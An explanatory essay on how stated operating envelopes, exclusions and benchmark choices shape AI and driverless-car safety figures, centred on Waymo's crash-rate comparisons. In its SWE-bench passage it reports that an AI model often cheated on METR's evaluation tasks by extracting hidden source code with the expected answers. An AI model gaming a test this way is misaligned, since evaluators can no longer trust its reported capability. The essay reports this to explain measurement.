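# How stated operating envelopes condition AI safety claims

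## What an operating envelope is and where it is written down

An operating envelope is the set of conditions under which a system's makers say it works as intended, such as certain roads and weather for a driverless car, certain patients for a medical device, or certain tasks for an AI model. Safety figures hold only under those conditions, but people often leave the conditions out when they quote the figures. On September 24, 2026, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, announced that its cars had 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers over 270 million miles in five metropolitan areas. The announcement does not mention road type or weather. On a separate data page, Waymo explains that the human crash rates come from surface streets, not freeways, and that its cities get no appreciable snow.

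Engineers took the word "envelope" from flight testing, where it means the range of speeds, altitudes and loads in which an aircraft can fly safely. Test pilots begin well inside the calculated limits and work outward, so for most of a test program they have flown only part of the calculated range. Similarly, an AI system's stated operating envelope is usually larger than its validated envelope, which is the part for which test or field evidence exists.

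### The operational design domain of a vehicle

Automated vehicles have the most detailed written envelopes. The usual term, operational design domain (ODD), comes from J3016, a standard of the engineering society SAE International. J3016 defines the ODD as the operating conditions in which a driving automation system, or one feature of it, "is specifically designed to function". The definition, which AVSC (2020) reproduces in a guide to writing ODDs, also covers restrictions of environment, geography and time of day, and the "requisite presence or absence of certain traffic or roadway characteristics". (AVSC is the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, a group of carmakers and ride-hailing companies.)

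A real entry can be short. The table shows Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026), which the company filed in California in August, next to a worked example that AVSC wrote for an imaginary service in Detroit.

| Condition | Waymo, California | AVSC's Detroit example |
|---|---|---|
| Roads | All types open to ride-hailing and delivery, including freeways, city streets, rural roads and parking lots | Mapped downtown streets with lanes at least 12 feet wide |
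| Speed | All speed limits | Up to 35 mph |
| Weather | All rain, fog and other conditions, but no driverless operation in widespread snow or ice on the road | Light rain, light snow and wind up to 31 mph; no densest fog, standing water or snow-covered road |
| Time | All hours | Sun at or above the horizon |
| Area | An area on an attached map | Inside a map boundary, minus the blocks around two public safety buildings |
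| Connection | No entry | Cellular connection required |

Waymo's entry names very few exclusions. Its limits come almost entirely from the map and the snow clause, and "all rain" includes no number that an outsider could check. Other companies have held much narrower permissions. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Testing Permit Holders* has listed Zoox as limited to 40 mph in Foster City and 45 mph in San Francisco, in clear conditions, light rain and fog. It has listed WeRide as approved for daytime only.

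AVSC would prefer numerical definitions. Its guide defines light rain as up to 0.10 inches an hour, heavy rain as more than 0.3 inches an hour, and the densest fog as fog that cuts visibility below 200 feet. But AVSC warns that a label such as "moderate rain" does not mean that the car measures rainfall. The label is a proxy for how much rain blocks the sensors, meant to give people a rough idea of when the service will run. It is therefore poorly suited to deciding afterwards whether a particular car was inside its ODD at a particular minute.

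ASAM, a standards association for automotive development and testing, asks that an operational design domain (ODD) place every attribute it lists clearly inside or outside the boundary, but concedes that the list can never be exhaustive. A condition nobody thought of, perhaps wildfire smoke, may therefore be neither inside nor outside the boundary.

### Automation levels and the safe stop

SAE's levels of automation, which run from 0 to 5, indicate who must act when a vehicle reaches the edge of its operating envelope. Up to level 2, a human driver supervises throughout. At level 3, the system drives, but a person in the driver's seat must be ready to take over when prompted. A level 4 system must stay within its ODD and handle its own failures without human help. Level 5 has no ODD limits, so AVSC leaves it out of its guide.

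The levels also affect how much testing an envelope needs. HORIBA MIRA's *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance* (2022), a report by the engineering consultancy and its partners for Britain's Department for Transport, points out that developers of driver-assistance features do not try to explore every rare combination of circumstances, because the driver remains responsible. From level 3 upward that reason no longer applies, because nobody has to be watching the road.

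A vehicle that cannot continue must reach a minimal risk condition, which is a stable, stopped state that keeps the risk of a crash low. Waymo's standard example, which HORIBA MIRA quotes, is a car that stops safely in a sudden snowstorm until conditions improve. Where the car stops matters, because a car stopped in a live freeway lane is not safe. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, the state's current rules for deploying such cars, asks manufacturers to describe how a car that fails would move out of active traffic lanes as far as practicable. Acceptable reactions for a car outside its ODD include handing the driving to a person in the car or a remote driver, and continuing until it reaches a place where it can make a controlled stop, so some driving outside the ODD is planned for.

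This is slightly at odds with another requirement in the same rules, that the maker certify it has designed the vehicle to be incapable of driving itself outside the ODD. That is feasible for geography. Waymo's software rejects destinations beyond the approved area and plans no route that leaves it. Weather is different, because a snowstorm can reach a car that is already on the road.

Faults can shrink an operating envelope. The documented operational design domain (ODD) describes a vehicle with no faults. If a sensor fails, the vehicle might still drive, but more slowly or only in good weather. HORIBA MIRA recommends a minimum equipment list, an idea from aviation, which names the parts that must be working before the vehicle may operate in a given mode.

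### Intended use in medicine and in model cards

Medical regulators define operating envelopes by purpose and patient population. In the United States, a device's intended use is its general purpose, and its indications for use name the disease or condition and the patients for whom the maker offers it. In 2018, for example, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized IDx-DR, an AI system for eye screening. Its indication was to detect more than mild diabetic retinopathy, a form of eye damage, in adults with diabetes who had no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, using one named model of camera. This excludes children, patients with known retinopathy, and clinics with a different camera.

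An indication covers fewer physical conditions than an ODD does. The lighting in the room and the training of the person taking the photograph appear in the instructions for use, if anywhere. A clinic can therefore meet the indication in full and still work in conditions unlike those of the trial.

The nearest equivalent for AI models is the model card, a short document that a developer publishes with a model, in a format that Google researchers proposed in 2018. Its intended-use section lists the uses and users the developer had in mind, and then the out-of-scope uses. A card for a model that summarizes English news stories might list legal advice and other languages as out of scope.

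"Out of scope" can mean that the developer never tested a use, that the model failed when tested on it, or that the license forbids it. An untested use might prove reliable in a proper trial, but a known failure is a reason to avoid the use, and a prohibition may have nothing to do with reliability. If a model card puts all three in one list, readers can't tell which reason applies to a given use.

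### Designed for, tested in, permitted in, met in use

The same confusion affects vehicles and medical devices, because a single word such as "domain" is used for several sets of conditions. HORIBA MIRA distinguishes the ODD, which records the design intent, from the target operating domain, which describes the specific route or area where an operator will actually run the vehicles.

The report illustrates the difference with roundabouts. Suppose the makers designed a shuttle for roundabouts with a lane radius between 4 and 25 meters, and the chosen town has roundabouts between 4 and 15 meters. The design covers the town's roundabouts, and it does not matter that the town has no larger ones. Then a survey of the route finds a roundabout with a radius of 3.8 meters. The target operating domain now includes a roundabout outside the ODD, and somebody has to extend the design or change the route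 before service begins.

A good survey makes such surprises less likely but does not rule them out. HORIBA MIRA therefore adds a third term, the current operating domain, for the vehicle's surroundings at a given instant, which may fall outside both of the other domains. ASAM makes a similar point with the term "operational domain", meaning the world as it is, and says that people commonly misuse the terms by confusing this with the ODD. The vocabulary is not settled. NIST, the American standards institute, has proposed "operational envelope specification", but HORIBA MIRA declined to adopt it because it found the usage inconsistent.

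Testing covers a different set of conditions again, and only a small one, because there are too many combinations to test. If a traffic scenario has *n* parameters, such as lane width or the speed of a cyclist, and testers divide each into *k* values, testing every combination takes *k*ⁿ cases. HORIBA MIRA's example has 20 parameters with 10 values each, which gives 10²⁰ cases. A simulator that ran a million of them every second would need about three million years. Testers therefore have to sample, and even clever sampling leaves most combinations untested. For this reason, the report advises testing on the route itself. Trials in Greenwich and Coventry would not justify approval for a route in Milton Keynes where the vehicle had never run.

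California requires a manufacturer to complete at least 50,000 autonomous miles on public roads "throughout the intended operational design domain" before it deploys an ordinary passenger vehicle. The rule sets no share for night, rain, fog or freeway driving, so two manufacturers could both meet it with very different amounts of evidence about each condition.

The conditions in which a system is permitted to operate can differ from those it was designed for or tested in. California bars heavy autonomous trucks from local roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, unless the road lies on a direct route between depots, terminals and similar sites. The rule applies even if a truck was designed for those streets and performed well on them in testing. Permission can also cover conditions that a particular body of evidence does not. Waymo's approved ODD includes freeways and rural roads, while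 its published crash comparison uses a surface-street benchmark in five metropolitan areas. Waymo may have good test evidence for the rest of its ODD, but the 82% figure doesn't cover it.

### Who draws the envelope and who may change it

A vehicle's maker defines its ODD. AVSC argues that this is all but unavoidable, because the ODD follows from the choice of sensors, the business model and the risks the company will accept, and no third party could discover all of it by testing. In AVSC's view, the outsider's role is to impose limits. The argument is convincing as engineering, but it comes from the companies that would define the ODDs, and it leaves a regulator dependent on the maker's own account of where the system stops working. California addresses this by requiring the maker to disclose the common conditions in which the vehicle cannot drive reliably, and to sign the list.

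After approval, the maker needs fresh permission for some changes and not for others. California requires an amended application before a company

- changes the automation level, the type of road or the geographic area;
- raises the maximum speed by more than 15 mph;
- removes a restriction that it had disclosed;
- adds a vehicle model, or alters the days or hours of operation.

The list does not include a speed increase of 10 mph, even though speed affects stopping distance and much else. Narrowing the envelope is easier, because Waymo reserves the right to restrict some or all of its cars at certain times of day, around certain road features or in certain weather. The envelope in force at a given time may therefore be smaller than the one on file.

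The regulator can also narrow the envelope. California's rules, finalized in April 2026, let the department restrict the areas, road types, weather or hours in which a company operates, or require a person in the vehicle, and lift the restriction once the company shows that it has fixed the problem. Emergency services can send an electronic notice to avoid an area, and the company must then direct its fleet away within two minutes. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) notes that the new rules do not change the California Public Utilities Commission's separate requirements for robotaxi operators.

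The British proposal would give customers a formal role. The manufacturer would submit a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough) for the vehicle, and the operator would submit another for the deployment. The operator, which knows the route, would therefore be responsible for the conditions on it. HORIBA MIRA expects that the manufacturer and operator will often be the same company in early services.

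The maker of a medical device proposes its intended use, the FDA reviews it, and a major change to that use requires a new submission. American law still lets clinicians use a lawfully marketed device for a purpose or patient that the label does not cover. A driverless taxi should refuse a trip beyond its map, but a clinician may use a screening tool outside its indication as a matter of professional judgment. The maker's accuracy figures do not cover that use.

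A model card has the loosest controls. The developer writes it and can revise it, generally without a regulator approving the wording first. A company that builds a product on the model chooses its own users and tasks, which may cover only some of the uses the card describes or go well beyond them. Unless the company runs its own tests, its only evidence comes from the developer and covers only the uses the developer tried.

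## How an exclusion changes a reliability number

A published failure rate usually describes the cases inside a system's operating envelope, but people also give the system cases that lie outside it. The failure rate over all cases is a weighted average:

overall failure rate = (rate inside × share of cases inside) + (rate outside × share of cases outside)

Suppose an AI system reads invoices, and its stated operating envelope covers only printed ones, on which it fails once in 10,000. It fails once in 100 on handwritten invoices, which make up 2% of those that arrive. Out of 10,000 invoices, the 9,800 printed ones produce 0.98 failures on average and the 200 handwritten ones produce 2. The overall rate is 2.98 failures per 10,000, about three times the stated rate, and handwritten invoices account for about two-thirds of the failures.

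The headline rate is still correct for printed invoices, but readers can't calculate the overall rate of 2.98 from it without knowing the share of excluded cases and how often they fail. The result is sensitive to both. If 5% of the invoices were handwritten, the overall rate would be 5.95 per 10,000. If the share were unchanged but handwritten invoices failed only once in 1,000, the overall rate would be 1.18, and the exclusion would hardly matter.

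The formula is a short version of one that software engineers have used for decades. Zhao (2026) sets out the full version in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*. An assessor takes every demand that users might make of a system, notes how often each one arises, and adds up the frequencies of those on which the system fails. The full set of frequencies is called the operational profile. Because some faults cause failures far more often than others, a count of known faults is a poor measure of reliability. Zhao cites a study of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years. Removing 100 of those would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2. Likewise, excluding one common condition can change a system's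 failure rate much more than excluding a long list of rare ones.

### Failures, exposure, benchmark and mix

The simplest way to lower a failure rate without changing the system is to leave out some failures but keep all the exposure, meaning the tasks or miles in which a failure could have happened. If a system fails 20 times in 100,000 tasks and its developer excludes 8 of those failures as user error, the rate drops from 2 to 1.2 per 10,000. A severity threshold has the same effect. Google's test cars had 11 crashes in about 1.3 million autonomous miles between 2009 and 2015. Kalra and Paddock note in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organization RAND, that seven of the 11 were too minor to require a report to the motor vehicle department. Counting all 11 gives a rate of 8.5 crashes per million miles, while counting only the other four gives 3.1. Either rate can be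 fairly compared with a rate for human drivers, provided the same threshold is applied to their crashes.

More often, an exclusion removes inputs from the total as well as failures. In 100,000 invoices, the system above fails about 30 times, 20 of them on the 2,000 handwritten invoices. Excluding handwriting leaves 10 failures in 98,000 invoices, so the rate drops from 3 to about 1 per 10,000. The rate would stay the same if the system failed as often on handwritten invoices as on printed ones, and it would rise if the system failed less often on handwritten ones.

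Coding tests for AI models show this effect on a small scale. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software problems. OpenAI reported that GPT-4.1 solved 54.6% of them after leaving out 23 whose solutions could not run on its infrastructure, so the score covers only 477. OpenAI added that the score would be 52.1% if those 23 counted as failures. If the model had solved all 23, the score would be 56.7%, so its score on the full set must lie between those two figures. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page describes such omissions as fairly common. GPT-5 was tested on 477 of the problems and Anthropic's Sonnet 3.7 on 489, while later Anthropic releases were tested on all 500, and Epoch itself leaves out 16.

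The effect can be far larger. METR (2026), an independent evaluation group, estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimate was about 11.3 hours under METR's standard rule, which counts cheating as failure, and more than 270 hours when cheating counted as success. R&D World reports that dropping the disputed runs removed the data for several long tasks and gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR regarded none of the three estimates as a robust measurement.

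An exclusion also changes the benchmark, which is the failure rate the system is compared with. Suppose a driverless fleet operates only on city streets in dry weather and crashes twice per million miles. If human drivers crash 4 times per million miles over all roads and weather, the fleet appears to have 50% fewer crashes. If they crash 2.5 times per million miles on those same streets in dry weather, the real advantage is 20%. In other places the human rate might be higher than average, and the wrong benchmark would then understate the advantage. Kalra and Paddock give two real cases. Motorcyclists die at about 20 times the overall American rate per mile, so excluding motorcycles lowers the human benchmark. Excluding unreported crashes also lowers it, because reported crashes ran at 190 per 100 million miles, while an estimate that includes unreported ones is 382. A vehicle with 300 crashes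 per 100 million miles is worse than the human average if only reported human crashes are counted, but better if unreported ones are included.

Even with a fixed boundary, the failure rate depends on the mix of easy and hard cases inside it. If a system fails on 1 in 10,000 easy cases and 20 in 10,000 hard ones, its overall rate is 2.9 per 10,000 when a tenth of the cases are hard, and 1.19 when one in a hundred is. A taxi company could lower its rate this way by closing one difficult district or by adding many quiet miles elsewhere. Blumenthal and Fraade-Blanar (2020) object to California's disengagement counts, which record how often a human safety driver takes over, for a similar reason. A mile of rural interstate counts the same as a mile of city driving, so the counts aren't a fair way to compare two companies, or one company with itself over time.

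Language models are at least as sensitive to the mix. Zhao cites an evaluation in which GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading-comprehension questions and 55.2% on another. A user whose questions were 80% of the easier kind could expect about 84% correct answers, and a user with the opposite mix about 62%. A model card that listed "reading comprehension" as a use would cover both users equally. Phrasing can matter as much as subject. Zhao also cites an experiment in which the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, an older open model, differed by up to 76 percentage points between prompt formats with the same meaning.

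### Risk and coverage

Some systems set part of their envelope case by case, answering when their confidence is high and declining otherwise. Researchers call this selective classification and measure it by coverage, the share of cases the system answers, and selective risk, the error rate among those answers. A developer can usually lower the risk by having the system answer fewer cases. The method in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) lets the user set a target risk, then looks for the selection rule that meets it with the highest coverage.

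Neither coverage nor selective risk means much alone. A system can have zero selective risk but be useless because it answers only the easiest question in a thousand, or have full coverage but be wrong most of the time. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The table adds coverage and selective risk, calculated from OpenAI's figures.

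| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage (questions answered) | 48% | 99% |
| Right answers, out of all questions | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong answers, out of all questions | 26% | 75% |
| Selective risk (wrong answers, out of those given) | 54% | 76% |

o4-mini ranks slightly ahead of gpt-5-thinking-mini on right answers, although it gave almost three times as many wrong ones. Ranking the models by selective risk alone would leave out that gpt-5-thinking-mini declined more than half the questions.

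Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, distinguish selective risk from generalized risk, which is the share of all cases that the system accepts and gets wrong. Generalized risk equals selective risk times coverage, so for gpt-5-thinking-mini it is 54% times 48%, or 26%. A patient whose scan the system has accepted needs the selective risk, while a hospital needs the generalized risk to estimate how many silent errors to expect among all its patients. However, a system that rejects every scan has a generalized risk of zero, so the hospital also has to look at coverage and count the errors of whoever reads the rejected scans.

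Coverage on a test set can be higher than coverage in use. If a system answers 95% of its test images, but the test excluded a fifth of the patients who come to the clinic, the published error rate applies to only 76% of the clinic's patients.

### How much failure-free experience proves

Many safety claims rest on an absence of failures. The "rule of three" gives an upper bound on the failure rate when a test has produced no failures. If a system fails with probability *p* on each trial, the chance of no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives almost exactly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 3,000 trials without a failure, one can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000.

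*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends the rule for samples of more than 30, but tells reviewers to ask first how thoroughly anyone looked for harm, because zero recorded events may only mean that nobody checked. Zhao warns that 2,000 responses from a language model can hold much less information than 2,000 independent trials, since the responses may share users, documents or earlier turns of a conversation.

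The 95% means that if the true failure rate were above the bound, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5%, as Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. It is not the probability that the system is good enough, which would also depend on what one had reason to believe before the test.

The rule applies to each subgroup separately, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out for age and sex groups in drug trials. Suppose the invoice system processed 30,000 invoices, drawn at random from everything that arrives, without a failure. That would support an overall bound of 1 in 10,000, but only about 600 of the invoices would be handwritten, and the bound for those would be 1 in 200. If the testers had used 30,000 printed invoices instead, the bound of 1 in 10,000 would apply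 only to printed invoices, and there would be no bound for handwritten ones. The system could fail on every handwritten invoice without the test revealing it, which would make the overall failure rate about 2%, or 200 times the stated bound.

Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to vehicles. Americans died in traffic at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher, a driverless fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to drive that far. Injuries and crashes are much more common, so 3.9 million miles without an injury, or 1.6 million without a crash, would be enough to match the reported human rates. These are minimum distances, because a real fleet will have some failures. If the fleet's death rate were 20% below the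 human one, the fleet would have to drive about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating the difference. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove safety against deaths by test driving before release.

Waymo's cars have since driven 270 million miles, nearly the minimum distance. But the calculation assumes that nobody has died and that the car can drive wherever and whenever a person can. Kalra and Paddock say a more limited vehicle needs a different human benchmark. On roads where people die at half the average rate, for instance, the minimum would be 550 million miles. One of Thomas's colleagues had concluded from the RAND graph that a million miles would settle the question for crashes. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a message to a system safety mailing list, Thomas (2016) added that this held only "under the same range and frequency of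 conditions" as for the human drivers.

Evidence from one envelope can give some support to a safety claim about another if an argument connects the two. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, considered a car that has driven safely through the winter and is about to drive in the same city in summer. They assumed 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous than winter, because adverse scenarios make up 9% of summer driving and 14% of winter driving. They then calculated the lowest confidence in the car's summer safety consistent with their assumptions. In their example, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios could replace only about 120 summer ones, and further winter driving added less and less.

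That was a favorable case because the car was moving to easier conditions. A company that widens its envelope usually moves to harder ones, such as from dry days to nights and snow, so it can't reasonably assume that the new conditions are no worse. Without that assumption or something like it, the old miles don't support the new claim. Zhao and colleagues also treat a move to another country or a major software update as something that may change the failure rate, so an assessor can't simply pool the miles from before and after.

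### The case for a narrow envelope

Keeping a system away from conditions it handles badly is one of the most effective safety measures available, and such exclusions are not inherently dishonest. Suppose the invoice system recognizes handwriting and passes those invoices to a clerk, who makes a mistake on 1 in 1,000. Failures on handwritten invoices fall from 2 to 0.2 per 10,000 invoices of both kinds, and total failures fall from 2.98 to 1.18. The exclusion prevents 60% of all failures, whereas making the system perfect on printed invoices would prevent only a third.

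A narrow envelope also lets a developer collect evidence while little is at stake. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a method called confidence bootstrapping, in which a company deploys its vehicles in stages. Each stage is governed by a deliberately pessimistic estimate of the chance that the vehicles will operate without failure for a limited period ahead. Safe driving raises the estimate, which can then justify the next stage.

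A conditional claim can be wholly true. The standard definition of reliability, which Zhao quotes, includes the conditions of use, so a reliability figure without conditions is incomplete rather than more ambitious. Zhao gives an example of a conditional claim, for a customer-support system. It covers a single billing-dispute conversation, for a stated customer population and software version, and requires 95% confidence that serious failures occur in fewer than 2.5% of conversations. It also has an expiry date and limits on what may change before then. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes a similar document for AI agents, listing the operational design domain, the permitted and prohibited actions, and the changes that would void the claim.

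The defense is a good one, but it assumes that the exclusion reflects how people will use the system. To help check this, a reader can ask whether the developer fixed the exclusion before seeing the results, whether the system or its user can enforce it, and whether the reader's own case falls inside the envelope.

#### Was the exclusion fixed before the results?

Someone who has seen the results can choose exclusions that improve them, even without meaning to. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from medicine, where researchers have restored excluded patients to trial analyses. *Individual Participant Data (IPD) Meta-analyses of Randomised Controlled Trials* describes a review of 133 cancer trials, 69% of which had originally excluded some patients after randomization. Those trials left out between 0.3% and 38% of their patients, often more from the group that received the new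 treatment. Restoring about 1,800 patients made the new treatments look worse, though usually only slightly. In an analysis of chemotherapy for soft tissue sarcoma, the apparent reduction in the death rate shrank from 15% to 10%.

How patients came to be missing from an analysis seems to matter more than how many are missing. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* reports on trials with a "modified" intention-to-treat analysis, in which researchers usually drop some of the randomized patients by a rule of their own. Odds ratios in those trials were about 20% lower on average, which made the treatments look better. Trials that simply lost more than a fifth of their patients showed no clear exaggeration. Each result comes from a single study, so the contrast is suggestive at most.

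Researchers can have legitimate reasons to exclude a participant after enrollment. *Exclusion of enrolled participants in randomised controlled trials* mentions patients who turn out never to have been eligible. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for trial protocols, asks researchers to keep every randomized patient in the main analysis and to define any other group in advance. METR's standard rule on cheating served a similar purpose, because without it METR could have chosen among its three estimates after seeing all of them.

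It can also be right to adopt an exclusion but wrong to apply it to past results. If driverless cars get stuck in floods, the company should stop driving them in floods, but its record for the months when the cars drove through water should still include those failures.

#### Can the system or its user enforce it?

An exclusion prevents failures only if something keeps the excluded cases out. A car's software can refuse a destination beyond the map, and a clinic can check that it owns the right camera. Stopping someone from asking a general chatbot for medical advice is much harder, whatever the model card lists as out of scope. Automatic detectors help, but they make errors. If the invoice system recognized only half of the handwritten invoices, the total would be 2.08 failures per 10,000, about twice the headline rate. When neither the system nor the user can tell that a case is outside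 the envelope, the published figure should include the failure rate for those cases.

#### Does the reader's own case fall inside?

The 2% share of handwritten invoices was an average over all customers. A company that receives only printed invoices can expect roughly the published rate of 1 failure in 10,000. A builders' merchant with 30% handwritten invoices, using the same software without a clerk, should expect 30.7 failures in 10,000.

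## Crash-rate comparisons for driverless and driver-assisted cars

Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes per mile than its human benchmark. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver and had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for the benchmark. Over that distance, Waymo had about 180 injury crashes, and human drivers would have had about 1,020 at the benchmark rate. Waymo counts any crash that hurt someone inside or outside the car, regardless of fault. It also reports 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag deployed and 95% fewer with a serious injury or a death.

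Outsiders can check much of the data behind Waymo's crash rate. The U.S. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) requires companies to report crashes of automated vehicles, and Waymo lists the report number of each crash it counts. The mileage comes from Waymo alone. The human crash rate is an estimate that depends heavily on Waymo's choices in calculating it.

### How Waymo builds the human rate

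To build its human benchmark, Waymo takes police crash records and state traffic counts for the counties where it operates, keeps only passenger vehicles and removes freeways. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, an earlier analysis by Waymo researchers Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, describes this as aligning the benchmark with the vehicle types, road types and locations of Waymo's driving.

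Waymo then adjusts the rate for where in each city its cars drive. It divides the map into cells of about half a square mile and weights the human crash rate in each cell by Waymo's own mileage there:

benchmark = sum over cells of (share of Waymo's miles in the cell × human crash rate in the cell)

Suppose people in a city have 6 injury crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs. If they drive 90% of their miles in the suburbs, the city average is 2.4, but a taxi fleet that drives half its miles downtown should be compared with a rate of 4. Waymo (2025) describes this adjustment in its release notes, weighting the human injury rate by where its cars drove. For data up to July 2024, this raised the human rate by 29%, from 2.97 to 3.84 per million miles, because Waymo's cars spent more time than other traffic in areas with many crashes.

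The last adjustment is for crashes that people never report to the police. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so Waymo divides the police-reported rate by about 0.68, which raises it by 47%. The table shows what the June 2026 result would be without these adjustments. Waymo did not make this calculation, which assumes that the 29% from 2024 still holds.

| Human benchmark | Injury crashes per million miles | Waymo's reduction |
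|---|---|---|
| As published | 3.77 | 82% |
| Without reweighting by location | 2.92 | 77% |
| Without the correction for unreported crashes | 2.56 | 74% |
| Without either | 1.99 | 66% |

The human crash rate needs some correction for unreported crashes, because Waymo must report any alleged injury, including ones that two human drivers might settle between themselves. The size of the correction is less certain because it is a national estimate, and Waymo acknowledges that reporting may differ between cities. The airbag comparison is a useful check because Waymo doesn't apply this correction to it, and it also shows an 82% reduction.

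### San Francisco's weight in the average

The 82% figure is an average across very different cities. Waymo's *From the road* (2026), posted in June, gives the same percentage for the miles its cars had driven by the end of March. The next table uses Waymo's city figures from that release. Expected crashes are the number human drivers would have had over the same miles, calculated by multiplying each city's mileage by its benchmark.

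| City | Waymo miles (millions) | Human injury crashes per million miles | Expected crashes | Waymo's crashes | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 80.6 | 2.03 | 164 | 46 | 72% |
| San Francisco | 67.1 | 7.25 | 486 | 47 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 51.8 | 2.42 | 125 | 47 | 62% |
| Austin | 15.8 | 3.35 | 53 | 11 | 79% |
| Atlanta | 5.4 | 6.60 | 36 | 5 | 86% |
| All five | 220.6 | 3.91 | 864 | 156 | 82% |
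| All except San Francisco | 153.5 | 2.46 | 377 | 109 | 71% |

San Francisco had 30% of the miles but 56% of the expected crashes. The overall reduction is an average of the city reductions weighted by expected crashes, so San Francisco's 90% has more weight than the other cities' reductions combined. Without San Francisco, the reduction is about 71%. The last row is again a calculation from Waymo's rounded figures, not a published result. The same calculation on the June data gives San Francisco 54% of the expected crashes and a reduction of about 73% without it.

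A 71% reduction is still large, and there is no reason to discard San Francisco's results. But for somebody in Phoenix or Los Angeles, the figure for their own city is more useful. The overall reduction would also shrink if Waymo added many miles in Los Angeles and few elsewhere, even if its cars drove as well as before in every city.

San Francisco's benchmark has fallen between releases. It was 7.47 per million miles in Waymo's data through December 2025, then 7.25 in March and 6.71 in June. This is most likely because the service has spread from the dense center to parts of the Bay Area where people crash less, although changes in the underlying human data could also have contributed.

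### Do freeway miles count?

Waymo's human benchmark excludes freeways, but its documents do not make clear whether Waymo's own freeway miles and crashes are also excluded. Waymo says it focuses only on surface streets because its freeway mileage is limited. But on the same page, it says the analysis includes all crashes of its cars operating without a human driver, and it describes the 271.3 million miles as all the miles driven that way in the five areas. The September 2025 release notes do not mention freeways, and the data files they describe have no field for road type.

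This did not matter in the early years, when driverless Waymo cars stayed off freeways. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) indicates that they were driving on freeways by June 2026, since it describes changes for cars that enter freeway construction zones.

If Waymo's total includes freeway miles, the benchmark is somewhat too high, because people crash less per mile on freeways. Correcting for this would probably change the 82% reduction only slightly. In 50 large American urban areas, the fatal crash rate on surface streets is 2.3 times the rate on freeways. If the same ratio holds for injury crashes and a tenth of Waymo's miles were on freeways, a benchmark with the same mix of roads would be 3.56 injury crashes per million miles, and the reduction would be 81%. With 30% of the miles on freeways, it would be 79%.

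A more serious problem is that the total could hide a poor record on freeways. With a tenth of its miles on freeways, Waymo could have crashed there at twice the human freeway rate. That would mean about 89 freeway injury crashes, which fits within its total of about 180. Nothing suggests that this happened, but the overall figure would be the same if it had.

### An outside comparison

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organization funded by American car insurers, has made the most thorough outside comparison. Its study, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), compared crashes of driverless Waymo cars between 2021 and 2024 with police-reported crashes of human drivers in the same areas and years. Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles, and human drivers drove about 222 billion.

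The IIHS researchers' main problem was that automated-vehicle companies then had to report almost any contact, while drivers commonly call the police only after something worse. Waymo deals with this by raising the human crash rate. The IIHS researchers instead removed minor incidents from the robotaxi side. They reduced 1,692 federal records to 977 separate incidents, then dropped those that took place off public roads, were not really crashes, or happened while a person was driving. They read the written descriptions of the remaining 736, which came from several companies, and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each incident to the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. Two of the three researchers had to agree on each classification. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 incidents, 64 of which involved a Waymo car with no human driver.

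These judgments are subjective, and the companies wrote the descriptions. But the federal records provide a partial check, because they often note whether the police were involved. The police were involved in 68% of the incidents the researchers rated "yes", 42% of those rated "maybe" and 16% of those rated "no". Counting only the incidents that involved the police would have given a total of about 180, close to the 159 the researchers kept.

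Waymo's overall rate was 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, or 68% lower. The results by city varied widely:

| City | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate per million miles | Human rate per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |

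The Austin figure is based on two crashes in a little over half a million miles. With one fewer crash, Waymo's rate there would have been 48% lower than the human rate instead of 3% higher. The San Francisco result is also uncertain. Assuming the human rate is exact, Waymo's 25 crashes there are statistically compatible with a crash rate about 4% to 58% below the human rate.

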